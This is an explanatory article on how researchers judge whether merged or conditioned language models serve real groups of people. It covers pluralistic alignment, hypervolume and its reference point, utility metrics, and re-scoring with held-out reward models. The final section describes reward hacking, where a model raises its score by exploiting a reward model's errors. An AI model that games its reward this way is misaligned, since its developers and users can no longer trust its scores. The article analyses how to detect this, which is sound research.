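# Evaluating whether interpolated or conditioned language models serve real groups of people

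## What interpolated and conditioned models are, and what serving a group means

The behaviour of interpolated and conditioned language models can be adjusted after training. An interpolated model's parameters are a weighted average of the parameters of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. A conditioned model changes its behaviour according to an extra input, such as a set of weights, the name of a group or a code that stands for a user. Researchers have proposed both as ways to serve people who want different things from language models. This work is part of pluralistic alignment, a field which holds that models should reflect disagreement between people instead of averaging it away, as is ordinary practice. Whether such a model serves a particular group has to be tested, and the result depends on what a study measures and whose judgement it uses.

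### Reward models and preference fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, this material is example answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like them. Preference fine-tuning adds information about worse answers. People, or sometimes other language models, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind.

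People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in their place. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula. Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x, and let y₊ and y₋ be the preferred and rejected answers. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This average, called the loss, shrinks as the preferred answers' scores rise above those of the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

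The formula has no term for who made the choice. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, a reward model fitted to all their choices learns a compromise. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this practice fits models to an average preference and treats variation around it as noise.

One remedy is to split the judgement into several objectives, which are quantities to maximise in training. An objective is usually one reward model's score for a quality such as helpfulness. Preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one, set how much each objective counts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, training maximises 0.7 times the helpfulness score plus 0.3 times the harmlessness score. However, every new set of weights needs a new training run, and in steps of 0.1 there are 11 possible settings for two objectives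 and 286 for four.

### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, replaced most of these runs with an average taken after training. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Take one pre-trained model and fine-tune N copies of it separately, each on a different reward model. The result is N experts with parameters θ₁ to θ_N.
2. Pick weights λ₁ to λ_N that are non-negative and sum to one, and compute λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, parameter by parameter. Each choice of weights gives a complete model.
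3. Try a range of weights on some validation prompts and keep the mixture that scores best on the user's own reward. If the user's preference weights are already known, use them as the λs.

Two objectives need only two training runs, however many mixtures anyone wants later, and each mixture takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging the copies' weights works because the copies share a starting point and stay close to it during fine-tuning; it fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a mixture scores at least as high on every reward as the same weighted average of the experts' scores. This held across their experiments, and they proved an approximate version for a simplified case.

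In one example of this effect, they trained two experts to summarise news, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for faithfulness to the source, then gradually moved the weight from the first to the second on a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi. With all the weight on completeness, the summary covers the killing of suspected vampires and the no-go zones that followed. As the weight moves to faithfulness, the summaries stay grammatical but mostly lose detail, until the last one is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

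Averaging models is a heuristic because the averaged model is not trained for the objective weights it is meant to represent. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, merged models trained at neighbouring objective weights and compared the merged models with models trained directly at the weights in between. Merging helped cover more trade-offs but did not consistently match direct training.

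### Giving one model a description of what to favour

Conditioning keeps a single model and changes its input. The simplest way is to write the desired balance into the prompt. In the method of Yang and colleagues, reward models score every answer in the training data. The scores go into the prompt next to the question, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers with those scores. After training, a rule converts a user's preference weights into target scores. For simplicity, they chose a rule that sets an objective's target to the highest score in the training data if its weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, and proportionally lower if its weight is smaller. With two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the first target is the maximum and the second is 40% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. The method took about a tenth of the computing time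 of repeated reinforcement learning.

Preference weights can also enter through the model's parameters. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a small trainable update to the model's layers and reserved places in it for these weights. During training they drew new preference weights at random for each batch of data, so that one model learned the whole range. They tested this with up to ten objectives.

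Other conditioned models take a description of people, such as a prompt that names a country, lists someone's age and politics, or sketches a persona. Sorensen and colleagues also point to early work on learned user embeddings, short lists of numbers that represent individual users and steer the model's answers. An embedding needs no demographic label, which is useful where labels predict little, but it is hard to interpret. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a learned component can predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group. They are equally wary of personas, because a plausible invented person can't replace a sampled respondent.

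### An objective is not a group

Rame and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that people differ in their opinions on aesthetics, politics and fairness, and that aligning a model to a consensus represents marginalised groups unfairly. Their language experiments don't address these differences between people. For summaries they used the two reward models for completeness and faithfulness. For a conversational assistant they used four reward models that all judge whether an answer is adequate but differ in architecture and training procedure, so mixing the four experts combines four estimates of much the same quality. The image experiments come closest to human taste because they use two scorers trained on aesthetic judgements, but the scorers differ in their image collections, and neither represents an identified group of raters. When Rame and colleagues estimated the benefit to users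 in general, they represented users by preference weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

Later work has the same gap. Zhong and colleagues warn that a single model can deepen biases against underrepresented groups, but they offer dimensions such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and formality. Tsoi and Dönmez write about stakeholders with different values, but use automatic scorers to measure qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity.

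The qualities are linked to people by the assumption that a group amounts to a set of preference weights. Tsoi and Dönmez describe stakeholders as weighting the same objectives differently. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the idea with labellers who agree on which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, but disagree about which is better overall. This assumption is strong because people also disagree about what counts as harmful, and Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety judgements vary around the world. If a harmlessness score comes from one pooled set of annotators, raising its weight applies the same notion of harm more strongly for everyone. Rame and colleagues show that, if the mixtures trace out the best available trade-offs, some mixture is optimal for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards. This result doesn't establish that real groups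 have such rewards. Neither Rame and colleagues nor Tsoi and Dönmez asked the members of any group what their weights were.

Sorensen and colleagues formally distinguish objectives from jurors. An objective takes a model and returns a number. A juror is a person, represented by a function that takes a question and an answer and returns how much that person values the answer. A "trade-off steerable" benchmark tests how well a model can move between different weightings of objectives. This property is related to hypervolume, which measures the range of score combinations that a set of models dominates. Sorensen and colleagues list parameter averaging among the promising procedures for this kind of steering. A model can score very well on a trade-off steerable benchmark without any juror evaluating its answers. A "jury-pluralistic" benchmark represents each juror separately and then combines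 their values.

An adjustable model can still be useful. Users who want shorter or more cautious answers can get them, and they make that choice instead of the engineer. Anyone who can adjust the model has this benefit. A stakeholder group, however, is an identifiable set of real people whose own judgements researchers can collect, and a claim that the model serves such a group needs evidence from those people.

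### Four meanings of serving a group

The evidence needed depends on what "serving" means. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism: steerable, distributional and Overton. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

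A model is steerable if its answer faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has specified. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first, for example, should argue coherently from that priority. When the condition names a group, a faithful answer must agree with what members of the group actually think. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's answers twice, without the condition and with it, and subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means the condition moved the model towards the group. A model can change its answers a lot and still fail this test, for instance by moving towards a stereotype.

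*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, where the perspective is the individual user's. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their stricter definition seems right for claims about groups.

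A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as the group does. When asked many times about the streets, it should favour broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and the status quo in 20%. A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the group's. A model that always favours broad expansion is at a distance of 0.5 from these residents. This match, also called opinion alignment, matters most when a model stands in for a population, as when researchers pilot a survey on it.

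An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views in its answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would set out all three positions, including the one that only a fifth of residents hold. Wu and Bodhwani measure both coverage, the share of the group's views that appear in the answer, and validity, the share of the views in the answer that the group supports. An answer that presents the three real positions and a fourth that nobody holds has full coverage but a validity of three quarters. If they measured only coverage, a model could improve its score by adding more and more views.

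In a fourth sense, a model serves a group if its members prefer the answers they get. This is closer to what most people would understand by being served. Testing it means showing members answers and letting them judge, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised fine-tuning in which people chose between, ranked and rated models. A resident who asks about car-free streets may care more about whether the answer explains which streets would close than about whose opinion it resembles.

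Serving a group better in one sense can mean serving it worse in another. Suppose each resident likes only an answer that takes their own side. A model that matches the group's shares exactly, and draws each answer at random, agrees with the person asking 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always backs broad expansion agrees 50% of the time, although it misrepresents the group and never gives the views of the other half. A model steered to each resident's known opinion would please them all but would risk "reinforcing their biases", a worry about personalisation that Rame and colleagues quote from earlier work.

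If serving a group means satisfying its members' preferences, we also need a rule for combining their satisfaction into one score. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules in which a parameter, α, sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0 the score is everyone's average satisfaction, and as α grows it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person. Suppose one model gives two people satisfaction of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both of them 0.45. The first model has the higher average, but the second is better for the worst-off person, and the data can't show which rule is right.

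### Whose judgements count

Each of these meanings also requires specifying a set of people. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify each study by which of the three forms of pluralism it pursues and by its "human reference", the people whose judgements define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still matches the combined population's 0.5 exactly, but it is off by 0.6 for each group.

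They applied this scheme to 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by October 14, 2026. Of these, 29 qualified by specifying both a pluralistic objective and an empirically grounded human reference. Some pursued more than one combination, which gives 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton entries concern a whole population, so no eligible study had tested whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup. Sixteen of the 41 works that did not qualify, including the study by Tsoi and Dönmez, had a defined objective or perspective but no specified human reference.

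Wu and Bodhwani note that the count describes only their own corpus. They assembled it through keyword searches and citation tracing, and each work was coded only once, with no second coder. The 70 works also do not include *Rewarded soups*, *Rewards-in-Context* or *Panacea*, so 29 out of 70 is not an estimate of how often research on interpolated models names a real group.

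## Pareto fronts and hypervolume computed from reward models

Researchers usually test an adjustable model by measuring how much of the range between its objectives it can cover. Reward models do the scoring, and no people take part. The procedure has changed little since 2023:

1. Choose a grid of preference weights. For two objectives, the usual grid runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 settings.
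2. Adjust the model to each setting, by mixing parameters or changing the input, and generate an answer to every prompt in a test set.
3. Score the answers with each reward model and average its scores over the prompts. Each setting now has one average per objective, so it becomes a point on a plot.
4. Drop the points that another point beats, and summarise the rest in a single number, usually the hypervolume.

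With more objectives, researchers use coarser grids. For ten objectives, Zhong and colleagues used steps of 0.25 and still needed 715 settings.

The averages in the third step hide differences between prompts. A point at (3, 3) can come from a model that scores 3 on both objectives for every prompt, or from one that scores (5, 1) on half the prompts and (1, 5) on the other half. With the second model, people who mostly ask the kind of question that scores (1, 5) would get average scores near (1, 5), though the plot shows (3, 3).

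### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let Jᵢ(π) be the average score of model π on objective i. Model π dominates model π′ if Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for every objective and Jₖ(π) > Jₖ(π′) for at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of score combinations that the Pareto-optimal models reach. For example, a model with scores (3, 3) dominates one with scores (2, 3), but models with scores (3, 3) and (4, 1) don't dominate each other, because each scores higher on one objective.

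Which models count as available depends on the experiment. Rame and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true front of a real task, since better data or a better algorithm could push it outwards. They therefore compared fronts that different methods produced under the same training procedure. A method with "Pareto" in its name may not offer a range of trade-offs. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, train a model towards a single compromise between objectives such as the sentiment and length of its answers, so users cannot adjust the trade-off.

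One whole front can also dominate another. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) defines this as the case where every point in the second front is dominated by at least one point in the first. This is the strongest result a comparison of fronts can give, because anyone who wants more of each score can do better with the first front, whatever their weights. However, Li and Yao note that the fronts competing methods produce usually don't dominate each other. One front may reach further at the ends while the other is higher in the middle, and choosing between them requires another rule.

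### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is one of the most popular rules. It needs a reference point r, which is a combination of poor scores. Each point p on the front spans a box between r and p, and the hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, with overlaps counted once:

HV(P, r) = volume of the union, over all p in P, of [r₁, p₁] × … × [rₘ, pₘ]

For two objectives the boxes are rectangles. If the reference point is (0, 0) and the front has two points, (a, b) and (c, d), the area is ab + cd − min(a, c) · min(b, d).

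If one front dominates another, its region contains the other's, so it has the larger hypervolume from any reference point below both. But a front can have the larger hypervolume without dominating. For example, front A might consist of the points (1, 4) and (4, 1), and front B of the single point (3, 3). Neither dominates the other, and which has the larger hypervolume depends on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), A covers 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 and B covers 9. Measured from (−4, −4), A covers 40 + 40 − 25 = 55 and B covers 49. From (−t, −t), A's hypervolume minus B's is 2t − 2, so the fronts tie at (−1, −1), and A's hypervolume is larger from any point further down that diagonal. A distant reference point favours fronts with extreme points, because each extreme score then adds a long strip of area.

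Li and Yao give an example of the same reversal with two larger sets, in which lower scores are better. The first set has the larger hypervolume (44 against 40) when the reference point is (11, 9), but the smaller one (48 against 49) when the reference point is (10, 11).

Researchers try to limit this freedom by convention. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes the usual practice of placing the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores, for instance by a tenth of the observed range. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply this rule to language models and take the worst scores over all the methods and weights they compare. The rule is sensible, but the result for two methods can then depend on a third. With only A and B in the comparison, the worst score on each objective is 1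 and the range is 3, so the reference point is (0.7, 0.7) and B wins by 5.29 to 1.89. Adding a third method that scores (−4, −4), worse than A and B on both objectives, moves the reference point to (−4.8, −4.8), and A wins by 68.44 to 60.84.

The reference point can also make the hypervolume depend almost entirely on one objective. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, describes a case with two quantities to minimise and a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). The first quantity varies only between 0 and 0.00001, and the second between 0 and 1. Improving the first barely changes the hypervolume, while reducing the second from 1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 10.9. Watanabe concludes that the reference point should be close to the observed scores.

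These choices matter more when hypervolume is the training target. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of a model together, five by default, to maximise their combined hypervolume. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used (0, 0) as the reference point. In the two-point formula, the products reward high scores, and subtracting the overlap rewards differences between the versions. The method is meant to give users a range of options when their preferences are unknown or hard to quantify. But *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) notes that the reference point affects which parts of a front a hypervolume-maximising set covers, so the options users get depend on that setting as well as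 on the shape of the trade-off.

### Which users each front suits

Users' preference weights give a different way to compare the fronts. Someone with weights (1, 0), who cares only about the first objective, gets 4 from front A and 3 from front B. Someone with weights (0.5, 0.5) gets 2.5 from either point of A and 3 from B. B is better for users who put between one third and two thirds of their weight on the first objective, and A is better for everyone else. This division doesn't depend on the reference point, so whichever front has the larger hypervolume, some users are better off with the other.

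Hypervolume can rise even when no user gains. Adding the point (2, 2) to front A raises its hypervolume from 7 to 8, measured from (0, 0). But a user who values a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that add up to 1, gets exactly 2 from the new point and could already get at least 2.5 from A. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, consider hypervolume inapplicable to such users for this reason. They add that one new point at an extreme can increase hypervolume greatly even if it interests hardly anyone, while a valuable point close to existing ones may add almost nothing.

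They recommend measuring users' utility, which is the value that users get from the scores. The expected utility metric lets each user pick the best point on the front and averages the results over a distribution of users:

EUM(P) = average over w of the highest value of w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ among the points p in P

This metric needs a distribution of weights but no reference point. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) spreads the weights evenly, which gives A a score of 3.25 and B a score of 3. If all users have moderate preferences, with weights spread evenly between one third and two thirds, B scores 3 and A scores 2.75. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is only meaningful with a good prior over users. An even spread is also a convention, and only data about real users could replace it.

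A related metric, maximal utility loss, is the most that any user loses by having a given front instead of the best available set of options. If that set contains all three points, A's largest loss is 0.5, for a user with equal weights, and B's is 1, for a user who cares about only one objective. The metric therefore favours A. Using it requires no assumption about how common each kind of user is, but it still requires assuming that every weighting deserves consideration.

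For conditioned models, researchers often use a stricter version of expected utility. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the behaviour a model produces when given the weights w, rather than the best behaviour a user could find by trying other settings. A model that reaches a good trade-off but produces it for the wrong weights therefore gets a lower score. This mistake doesn't affect hypervolume, which doesn't depend on which weights produced each point.

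### Early results, and what the scores were

Rame and colleagues compared their averaged models with training a separate model for each weighting, which takes more computation. They started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. They measured the area between the front and an ideal point above it, so lower scores are better. On summaries of Reuters news, separate training did modestly better, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. In an image-captioning experiment, both scored 0.140.

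Two training runs gave fronts about as good as those from many runs. Rame and colleagues also found that when users' weights were spread evenly, separate training needed far more than two runs to match the expected reward of averaging. But each hypervolume is a single figure without a range, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse a difference as small as the one on Reddit, which was less than 1%. Watanabe criticises the common practice of presenting fronts without showing how they vary between runs, and suggests plotting the region that a given share of repeated runs reached.

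The size of a hypervolume is meaningful only within its own experiment. Zhong and colleagues twice compared Panacea, their conditioned model, with averaged models on helpfulness and harmlessness, starting both times from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 2. In the first test, they trained with reinforcement learning and scored with reward models, and Panacea's hypervolume was 62% larger (840.45 against 519.38). In the second, they trained with direct preference optimization and scored each model by the share of labelled answer pairs on which it favoured the preferred answer. Panacea's hypervolume was then 6% larger (0.337 against 0.318).

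Panacea's largest experiment had ten objectives, including humour, formality, creativity and sycophancy, and Panacea won by 0.12 to 0.01. A Llama 3 model was prompted to write answers with each quality, and the trained models were scored by how well they predicted those answers. A better score for humour means a closer match to what Llama 3 wrote when told to be humorous. The experiment shows that one model can learn ten styles and mix them, but no reader judged the humour of its answers.

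A model can also have a high hypervolume when many of its answers are broken. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted answers as collapsed if they had fewer than five words or repeated a phrase of up to four words so that it appeared more than three times. Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues that writes target scores into the prompt, had a hypervolume of 0.6325, and 41.88% of its answers were collapsed. MODPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that trains one model per weighting, had a lower hypervolume of 0.5074, but only 13.99% of its answers were collapsed, so a person might well prefer it.

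The counting rule is crude, and the hypervolume comparison isn't quite fair. Gu and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context at 11 settings but MODPO at only five, because it takes more compute. Adding points never lowers a hypervolume and can raise it, so the extra settings may explain part of the gap. Their own method had the largest hypervolume, 0.7526, and the lowest collapse rate, 7.03%. The two measures can therefore agree, but hypervolume alone would not have shown that more than a third of another method's answers were repetitive or nearly empty.

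### Four measures in one experiment

Lee and colleagues provide the fullest recent comparison. Their method, MAESTRO, conditions one model through its prompt, which opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and then describes each objective. They use reinforcement learning to train the model to maximise the weighted sum of the reward models' scores.

MAESTRO differs from earlier conditioned models in how it chooses the weights for training. Earlier models drew them from a fixed distribution, which can leave some weights neglected. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted score by 0.1 for 80% of the weights drawn and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 20%. The average rises by 0.06, so training on the average favours the change, even if that 20% already had the lowest scores. MAESTRO keeps adjusting the distribution during training to draw more of the weights on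 which the current model does worst. None of the three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried worked everywhere. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four methods that need less compute and with separate training for each weighting. All started from LLaMA-2-7B. Two of the four methods average models: rewarded soups, from Rame and colleagues, and Bone Soups, which first trains each expert on a mixture of rewards. The other two, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, use conditioned models. Lee and colleagues report averages over five training runs with different random seeds for MAESTRO and each of the four methods.

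Let s(w) be the weighted score of the answers that a model gives when set to the weights w. Besides hypervolume, Lee and colleagues calculate three quantities over the grid:

- The weighted return is the average of s(w).
- The worst-served return is the lowest s(w).
- The preference gap is the highest s(w) minus the lowest.

Higher is better for every measure except the gap. The first results are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions:

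| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted return | Worst-served return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 |

MAESTRO is first in every column, and its leads in hypervolume and both returns are much larger than the variation between runs. It is also first on all four measures for humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.867 compared with 6.976 for the runner-up, Bone Soups.

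MAESTRO still isn't the best choice for every weighting. The score at the best-served weights, which is the worst-served return plus the gap, is 1.921 for MAESTRO, 2.410 for Bone Soups and 2.325 for rewarded soups. According to these reward models, a user whose weights are the ones Bone Soups serves best would do better with Bone Soups. MAESTRO raised the bottom of the range much more than the top, as its training method would suggest.

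The second set of results is for summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model judges how good the summary is, and the other judges whether it stays faithful to the post:

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted return | Worst-served return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
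| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

No method here is best on every measure. MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume, but its lead over Bone Soups is 0.008 and its standard deviation across runs is 0.111, so the two are effectively tied. Bone Soups has the highest worst-served return, and Rewards-in-Context has the smallest gap. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume, 0.790, but the highest weighted return, 0.670.

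Panacea's seemingly contradictory result can arise when a model scores much higher on one objective than the other. For example, if one model scores (5, 0) whatever weights it receives and another always scores (2, 2), the first has the higher weighted return averaged over an even grid (2.5 against 2) but the lower hypervolume measured from (−1, −1) (6 against 9). Hypervolume multiplies the margins on the two objectives, so it penalises a lopsided model, while the weighted return adds the weighted scores, so a very high one can make up for a low one. The lopsided model also has the lower worst-served return and the larger gap, as Panacea does. The published averages are not enough to tell whether Panacea's summaries were lopsided in this way, but its score at the best-served weights, 2.521, is the highest of the five methods.

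### The worst-served weights are not a group

The "worst-served preference" in this work is one of the 11 weightings on the grid. Lee and colleagues chose the grid for even coverage, and they have no data on how many people, if any, hold each weighting. A worst-served return of 0.760 is therefore the lowest weighted sum of two reward models' scores, not a measure of how well any neglected group is served. Hypervolume could instead use the satisfaction of real parties as its axes, but all these experiments use automatic scores.

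Even as a statement about weights, the measure depends on each reward model's scale. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because its loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would not change the reward model's accuracy, but it would raise s(w) by 1 for a user who wants only helpfulness and leave it unchanged for one who wants only harmlessness. The worst-served weights could therefore move from one end of the grid to the other even though the answers stayed the same. Multiplying one reward model's scores by a constant has a similar effect on the weighted return. Rankings by hypervolume stay the same under both changes, provided that the reference point is shifted or scaled with the scores.

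Lee and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the preference gap, which is that it can be small because the model ignores the weights. The imaginary model that always scores (2, 2) gives everyone the same answers, so its gap is zero, the same as for perfectly even service. A large gap does not show that a model responds to the weights either, since the model stuck at (5, 0) has a gap of 5. Lee and colleagues therefore read the gap together with the worst-served return and the front itself.

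### Control, comparison and conflict

A front does provide good evidence that a model responds to its weights. When the points move steadily from one end to the other, changing the weights changes the answers in ways that affect their scores. Lee and colleagues give an example in which MAESTRO is asked which animals someone can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks, rabbits and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and carry a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. The refusal also shows how narrowly a scorer can measure harmlessness, since a person who worries about harm might prefer the answer with the legal advice.

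The control can extend beyond the objectives used in training. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its instructions, to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also tested the reverse. The trained models covered most of a front on the new pair. The starting model, given the same instructions, hardly changed its answers and covered a range only a quarter to a fifth as wide. This suggests that training had taught the models to follow stated percentages in general, rather than just to produce two particular kinds of answer.

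Engineers can also compare fronts alongside the computing time each method takes. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO took 8.95 hours on one type of graphics processor. Rewarded soups took 18.53 hours, Panacea 20.37, and separate training for all 11 weightings 101.94. If a faster method produces a front that is as good or better on the same scores, an engineer has a reason to choose it.

Such rankings may hold only within one study. Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups on BeaverTails, while Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset (7.717 for Panacea and 8.790 for rewarded soups). Lee and colleagues had rebuilt Panacea because they had no code for it that would run in their training system. Gu and colleagues, using a different dataset, found that Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups (0.6325 against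 0.3605), but Lee and colleagues found a smaller one (6.603 against 8.790). Rewards-in-Context took about a seventh of the computing time of rewarded soups in Gu's study and slightly more time in Lee's. In all three studies, the researchers' own new method had the best main results. People publish methods that work in their setting, so a single table of hypervolumes is weak evidence that one method is better in general. Lee and colleagues also re-scored existing answers with other reward models, which tests whether a ranking depends on which reward models are used.

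A front also reflects how far the chosen scores conflict. Lee and colleagues measured this conflict separately by taking answers from a model trained for neither objective and counting how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated reward models would agree on about 50% of pairs. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26.1%, so the answer that scored higher on one usually scored lower on the other, and the methods had a wide range of trade-offs to cover. The two summary reward models agreed on 43.6%, which is closer to chance and leaves a narrower range.

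When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with another one, the new model's agreement with the faithfulness scorer was 43.8%. MAESTRO's front then shrank to a single point, with nearly identical summaries for all 11 weightings, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. The length of a front therefore depends partly on the scorers. Even if readers disagreed strongly about what makes a good summary, the front would still be a single point if neither reward model measured what they disagreed about.

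## Re-scoring the same models with other reward models

In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues scored the finished models with the same reward models used to train them. This test is partly circular because training adjusts a model to score highly on a particular reward model. A high score afterwards shows only that the training met this goal. The answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One way to find out is to score the same answers with a held-out reward model, meaning one that was not used in training.

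### How a second scorer exposes errors in the first

A reward model's score can be written as r = v + e, where v is the value of an answer to the people whose judgement the reward model stands in for, and e is the reward model's error. Training can raise r by raising v, e or both. Suppose v and e vary independently across answers, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and the same spread. An answer that scores 2 then has, on average, a value of 1 and an error of 1, so half of the apparent gain is error. A second reward model with unrelated errors would give that answer an average score of 1. If the two models shared half of their error variance, the average would be 1.5. If their errors were identical, the second score would also be 2, and re-scoring would not detect the error.

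When a model raises its score by exploiting such errors, researchers call it reward hacking. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of it. *Helping or Herding?* (Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar results on familiar answers can give very different scores once developers use them to train a language model, because the training produces unfamiliar kinds of answers.

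Some recent work still uses the same scorer to train and evaluate models. *MINT* (2026), a method for balancing two objectives, takes every score from one frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same instructions and weights in training and evaluation. This treats the competing methods evenly, but a method that is better at exploiting the scorer's errors will still score higher.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) used a second rater as a partial check on its mathematics results. One language model had both labelled the training preferences and rated how engaging the finished solutions were. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate solutions to 500 problems. It rated 96.8% of the trained model's solutions as engaging, against 84.2% for the starting model, so the gain was not specific to the first rater. But GPT-4o used the same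 instructions, including the same definition of "engaging", and the test compared the trained model with its starting point rather than with a rival method.

### MAESTRO under held-out reward models

Lee and colleagues re-scored the answers that each rival method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, replacing both reward models. The answers were to prompts from BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Both original reward models started from GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model. One was trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons and the other on its helpfulness comparisons.

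MAESTRO led the main comparison and still had the outermost front on both datasets after re-scoring. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks of the original reward models. The re-scored fronts are plotted without hypervolumes, so it is hard to say how much of the lead remained.

The front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it to the method's use of target scores, which ties what it learns to the reward models that supplied them. The arithmetic above suggests another reason. At the ends of the front, the prompt asks for the highest scores in the training data, and answers with very high scores are the ones the reward model is most likely to have overrated. Neither explanation is certain, since the other methods also optimize for high scores from the same reward models.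 The collapse changed the distances between methods more than their order, since Rewards-in-Context was already last by hypervolume on BeaverTails.

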